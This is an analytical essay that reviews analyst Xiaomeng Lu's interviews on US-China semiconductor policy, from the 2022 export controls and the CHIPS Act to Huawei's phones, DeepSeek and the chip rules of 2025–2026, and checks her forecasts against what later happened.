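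Chipmakers label each manufacturing generation in nanometres, and smaller numbers mean newer and denser chips. The 2022 rules set the threshold for processors at roughly 14 nanometres.

### The "lukewarm war" and the subsidy race

A year before those rules, the Technology Policy Institute asked Lu whether the West was in a technological cold war with China. She called it "a lukewarm war". Huawei had lost access to important chipmaking technology, but business surveys showed that most companies were keeping to their plans and that the two economies still depended heavily on each other. China's latest five-year plan promoted technology self-reliance, meaning less dependence on foreign technology. Lu thought the term "self-reliance" exaggerated what was possible and that complete decoupling was unrealistic for either country.

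Lu still took China's effort to build a chip industry seriously. Party leaders believed they could not wait 10 or 15 years for the market to produce one. They had also seen Huawei's chip design branch make a breakthrough with state support and punishing work schedules, and some engineers hoped to repeat this in other areas where China relied on foreign suppliers. Lu wondered whether this was the right lesson to draw from Huawei.

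Wallsten then asked where the chip market would be in five years, with so many governments subsidising it. Lu offered three scenarios for that period, which ended in October 2026.

In her optimistic scenario, governments would notice that the subsidies cost a lot and returned little, and would cut them back. That did not happen. President Trump attacked the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that subsidises semiconductor manufacturing in the United States, but in 2025 Congress raised a related tax credit for chip factories from 25 to 35 percent. The government also converted grants for Intel into a stake of about 10 percent in the company. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, summarised an NPR report that described the stake as part of wider efforts to rely less on foreign chipmakers.

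In her less optimistic scenario, most governments would run out of money. The big spenders have shown little sign of this. China started a third national chip fund in 2024, worth 344 billion yuan, or about $47 billion. Germany lost its largest subsidised project when Intel cancelled a factory in Magdeburg in 2025, but the shortage of money was Intel's rather than the government's.

The outcome came closest to her middle scenario, in which some countries spend effectively and make progress, which gives them a reason to continue. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that leads the industry, began making advanced chips in Arizona in late 2024 and then greatly expanded its plans there. Lu had also said that a new national champion might take five years or less to grow. China's best candidate is probably ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), which by 2025 was the world's fourth-largest maker of standard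 computer memory.

Lu deserves only modest credit for this, because she gave no probabilities and her scenarios covered most of what could have happened. The American goal she described, 20 to 30 percent of world capacity, remains distant. The Semiconductor Industry Association and Boston Consulting Group forecast in 2024 that the United States would have 14 percent of world capacity by 2032, though it would have 28 percent of the capacity for the most advanced processors.

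### Sullivan's speech and military chips

By her next long interview, the Technology Policy Institute's *Unpacking US-China Tech Policies with Xiaomeng Lu* (2023), the conflict had intensified. She traced the change to a speech by Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, which she called a watershed. Chinese observers, she said, had hoped Biden would be very different from Trump, but now saw that the two differed "in style, not in substance". She thought the speech pointed towards containing China or, more realistically, slowing it down.

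Lu dated Sullivan's speech to October 2022, but he gave it on 16 September, three weeks before the chip rules. She also softened it a little by saying that the United States had to stay "multiple generations ahead". Sullivan said that staying a couple of generations ahead had been the old policy, and that the new aim was "as large of a lead as possible". Unlike a lead of several generations, that aim has no point at which the United States can stop, which helps explain why the rules kept tightening.

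Lu doubted that a lead in the newest chips would bring much military advantage. Most military equipment, including fighter jets and smart missiles, uses much older chips, which she put at roughly 60 to 100 nanometres. Russia and Iran could still find such parts on commodity and grey markets. She acknowledged that nobody publishes which chips the most advanced American weapons contain.

This is a good argument against controls meant to keep chips out of missiles. But when the Commerce Department announced the 2022 rules, it was more concerned with supercomputers and AI systems that could help China design weapons and speed up military decisions. A computer that simulates a nuclear warhead benefits from the newest chips even if the warhead carries old ones. This use is the stronger part of the government's case, and Lu did not address it in the interview.

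### The CHIPS Act and her alternative

Lu said she was not fully convinced by either of the main arguments for the CHIPS Act. Supporters warned that a war over Taiwan could cut off more than 90 percent of high-end chip production. She wanted to know how likely such a war was before accepting the cost. Supporters had also cited the pandemic chip shortage, an argument she called opportunistic because by 2023 there was a glut and many production lines stood idle. The new factories would open years later, in a market nobody could foresee. They opened during a boom in AI chips, which Congress had not planned for when it passed the law.

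She also thought the law's conditions for applicants were too demanding. They had to meet labour and environmental standards, accept limits on expansion in China and share any revenue above expectations with the government. Some had to provide childcare, the condition she liked best. Large companies had lawyers to handle these requirements, but she did not know how small and medium-sized ones would manage. The biggest awards went to large companies such as Intel, TSMC, Samsung and Micron, although few small companies could have built an advanced factory anyway.

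Lu thought the United States was copying a policy that Asian governments had practised for decades but that the American political system was poorly designed for. She also saw flaws in the Chinese version, in which officials gave money to people they knew. Investigators had since pursued managers of the national chip fund for corruption.

She wanted to rely instead on what had made Silicon Valley succeed: the free movement of capital, talent, information and data. She favoured giving permanent residence to foreigners who earn American doctorates in science and engineering. The technology industry was already promoting that idea when she worked on the policy about ten years earlier. She conceded that her preferred policies were politically unlikely. In September 2025 Trump instead imposed a $100,000 fee on new applications for H-1B visas, which many foreign engineers use.

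Openness helps more with inventing chips than with deciding where to make them. Silicon Valley produced Apple and Nvidia under the policies Lu praised, but most advanced manufacturing moved to Asia in the same decades. A government worried about a blockade of Taiwan would still need factories elsewhere.

Her claim that the subsidies and the controls worked against each other was better supported. She recounted a complaint by Intel's chief executive, who had told the White House that a subsidised factory needs customers and that the controls were taking away his Chinese ones. *Balancing the Ledger*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, describes the same problem. It finds that the controls significantly hurt China's chip industry, but that American companies are losing sales there that would have paid for their next generation of technology.

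### Leaving the Entity List

Lu told Wallsten that the deputy head of the Chinese embassy had complained to her the previous week that Washington was listing about one Chinese company a day and offered no criteria for removal. At that rate, Washington would list about 730 companies in two years, more than the Biden administration had added. When Wallsten asked whether a listed company had any way to get off the list, Lu gave her own view, saying, "There's no due process at all."

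This is not literally true. The export regulations allow a listed organisation to request its removal in writing and give its reasons. A committee from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, and sometimes the Treasury, reviews the request, and the Commerce Department must reply in writing.

"Very little due process" would have been accurate, however. The committee can add a company by majority vote but needs unanimity to remove one. Companies usually get no hearing before they go on the list, the regulations set no conditions that would guarantee removal, and a company cannot appeal a refusal within the department. Congress has also exempted export control decisions from most of the ordinary law under which courts review government agencies.

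The department does sometimes remove organisations from the list. Five weeks after the interview, it removed a forensic institute belonging to China's police ministry as part of an agreement with Beijing on fentanyl. Diplomacy seems to have mattered more in that case than any written argument. In 2024 the department removed Sandvine, a Canadian network technology company, eight months after listing it, because Sandvine had promised to leave dozens of undemocratic countries.

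### How many phones Huawei could make

In late August 2023 Huawei released the Mate 60 Pro, a phone with a 7-nanometre processor that the Chinese company SMIC had made despite the controls. Lu explained that SMIC had pushed older machines to their limit. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the newest lithography machines, which print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, and China has never been able to buy one. An older machine can draw similarly fine lines by exposing the same layer several times, but this takes longer and ruins more chips.

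The importance of Huawei's phone depended on how many the company could make. Lu cited the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, who had said there was no evidence that Huawei could make it at scale. Huawei had sold about a million, while Apple typically sold three million phones a month in China. Lu asked whether Huawei could really take market share from its competitors if it made only a million every three or six months.

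At those rates Huawei would have sold between an eighteenth and a ninth as many phones as Apple. But by her own figure, Huawei had sold a million of the phones in the six weeks since their release, which is about 700,000 a month, or nearly a quarter of Apple's rate.

Huawei soon went far beyond that. According to the research firm Canalys, it shipped 46 million smartphones in mainland China in 2024, while Apple shipped about 43 million, down 17 percent. Huawei's total includes cheaper models, so it is not a count of 7-nanometre chips. Even so, it is enough to settle Lu's question about market share, and her doubts about volume look too strong. Her 2021 remarks about Huawei's record of working around obstacles were a better guide.

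Lu was right that Huawei remained well behind technically. German broadcaster DW reports that Huawei's latest phones still use 7-nanometre-class processors, comparable to those TSMC released in 2018. Lu also cited other analysts' view that China would need at least ten years to build its own version of ASML's most advanced machine. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had a prototype that could produce the necessary light but had not yet made a working chip.

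Two of her smaller predictions held up. She expected Chinese companies to hoard ASML's older machines before Dutch restrictions took full effect in January 2024, and China accounted for 46 percent of ASML's machine sales in the third quarter of 2023. She also expected Washington to update its chip rules within days, and it did so a week later.

### The December 2024 controls and DeepSeek

On 2 December 2024 the Biden administration restricted another 24 types of chipmaking equipment and the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and added 140 Chinese companies to the Entity List. Lu told GZERO Media, which her employer owns, that the administration had left the Chinese chipmaker CXMT off the list to appease Japan, whose companies supplied CXMT. She expected Trump to act more unilaterally and make fewer concessions to allies.

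The evidence on that forecast is mixed. In August 2025 the Trump administration cancelled a concession to South Korea that Lu had described in 2023, the standing permission for Samsung and SK Hynix to bring American equipment into their Chinese factories. It later gave both companies annual licences, so South Korea kept part of the concession. Her comment did not cover how much Trump would concede to Beijing, which was the larger surprise.

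China answered the December controls within a day by banning exports to the United States of gallium, germanium, antimony and some very hard materials. Lu called this an escalation. She thought Beijing wanted the attention of Trump's team and was frustrated that it had no channel to them.

On 20 January 2025, the Chinese AI company DeepSeek released R1, a model that rivalled the best American ones at what appeared to be a fraction of the cost. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, briefly lost more than $600 billion in market value, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. Lu told GZERO that the model exposed "the limits of the US export control system" and that technology had developed in ways regulators had not anticipated.

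Defenders of the controls replied, with good reason, that DeepSeek's success showed what a gap in the rules had allowed and was little evidence of how Chinese companies would do once it closed. DeepSeek had trained the model underlying R1 on Nvidia's H800, a chip designed to fall just within the 2022 limits, and Washington did not ban the chip's sale to China until October 2023. The company's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had said in 2024 that his problem was the chip bans, not money. Efficient training methods also help American companies, which can use them on many more chips. McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, argued that Huawei could not catch up with Nvidia and that the controls should stay.

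This reply does not refute Lu, who spoke of limits and did not say the policy had failed. But it suggests that the regulators' main mistakes were a badly drawn threshold, which they had already corrected, and a failure to foresee more efficient AI.

### Minerals and the reversal of American policy

In October 2025 China restricted exports of rare earths, metals found in magnets, cars and missiles, much as Washington had restricted exports of chips. Chatham House's *China's new restrictions on rare earth exports send a stark warning* (2025) said the new rules required licences to export the technology for mining and processing rare earths. Foreign companies might also need Beijing's permission to trade products containing them outside China. CSIS's *China's New Rare Earth and Magnet Restrictions Threaten U.S. Defense Supply Chains* called the rules China's most consequential measures yet against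 the defence sector.

Lu told Swanson and Tobin that it "scares the rest of the world" how far China would go in disrupting supply chains. In 2021 she had seen mutual dependence as a reason to think the conflict would stay lukewarm. The minerals dispute showed that each government could also use the other's dependence against it. Mutual dependence may still have limited the damage, since both sides backed down within weeks. China paused the rules, as The New York Times (2025) reported on 30 October, and Washington suspended its rule extending the Entity List to subsidiaries of listed companies.

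Trump then loosened the chip controls themselves. He had already allowed sales of the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip made for China, and on 8 December 2025 he approved sales of the much more powerful H200. Fudan University, citing Reuters, says that by the Beijing summit in May 2026 the Commerce Department had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy the H200, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance.

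None of the chips had shipped by 19 September, according to *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026). Much of the resistance came from Beijing, which had discouraged purchases of Nvidia chips since the previous year. *China's AI ascent leaves Trump a stark choice* (Cao and Ji, 2026) describes an effective ban on the H20, a refusal of the H200 and DeepSeek's move to Huawei's chips. Chris Miller, a historian of the industry, told GBH's *In the shadow of U.S. export controls* (2025) that China did not trust American supply chains and was "dead set" on building its own.

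Beijing was therefore willing to give up more for self-reliance than Lu's 2021 remarks implied. She was still right that China could not soon do without foreign technology. Tim Rühlig, a China specialist at an EU research institute, told DW that China's chip industry faced a "brick wall" and might need a decade to catch up. *US export controls actually helped China iron out tech supply chain 'chokepoints'* (Hale, 2026) covers a report with a more optimistic assessment of China's progress.

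Any public comments by Lu on Trump's chip sales or Beijing's refusal are hard to find.

The US tightened its chip export rules again on 16 November 2026. *China-US tech tensions flare ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (2026) reports that exports of advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil now need licences, because of the risk that buyers will pass them on to China. Data centres anywhere also need a licence to provide large amounts of advanced computing power to companies based in China. Without this rule, a Chinese company could rent chips in Malaysia that it could not import.

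Lu had raised this possibility three years earlier, in October 2023. She said that officials had planned to extend the controls to cloud computing, and that the talk had died down perhaps only because Biden wanted a smooth meeting with Xi that November. She thought something more drastic might follow in 2024. She was right about the direction, but the rule came later than she had suggested. Trump's administration announced it the day before he was due in Shenzhen to meet Xi.
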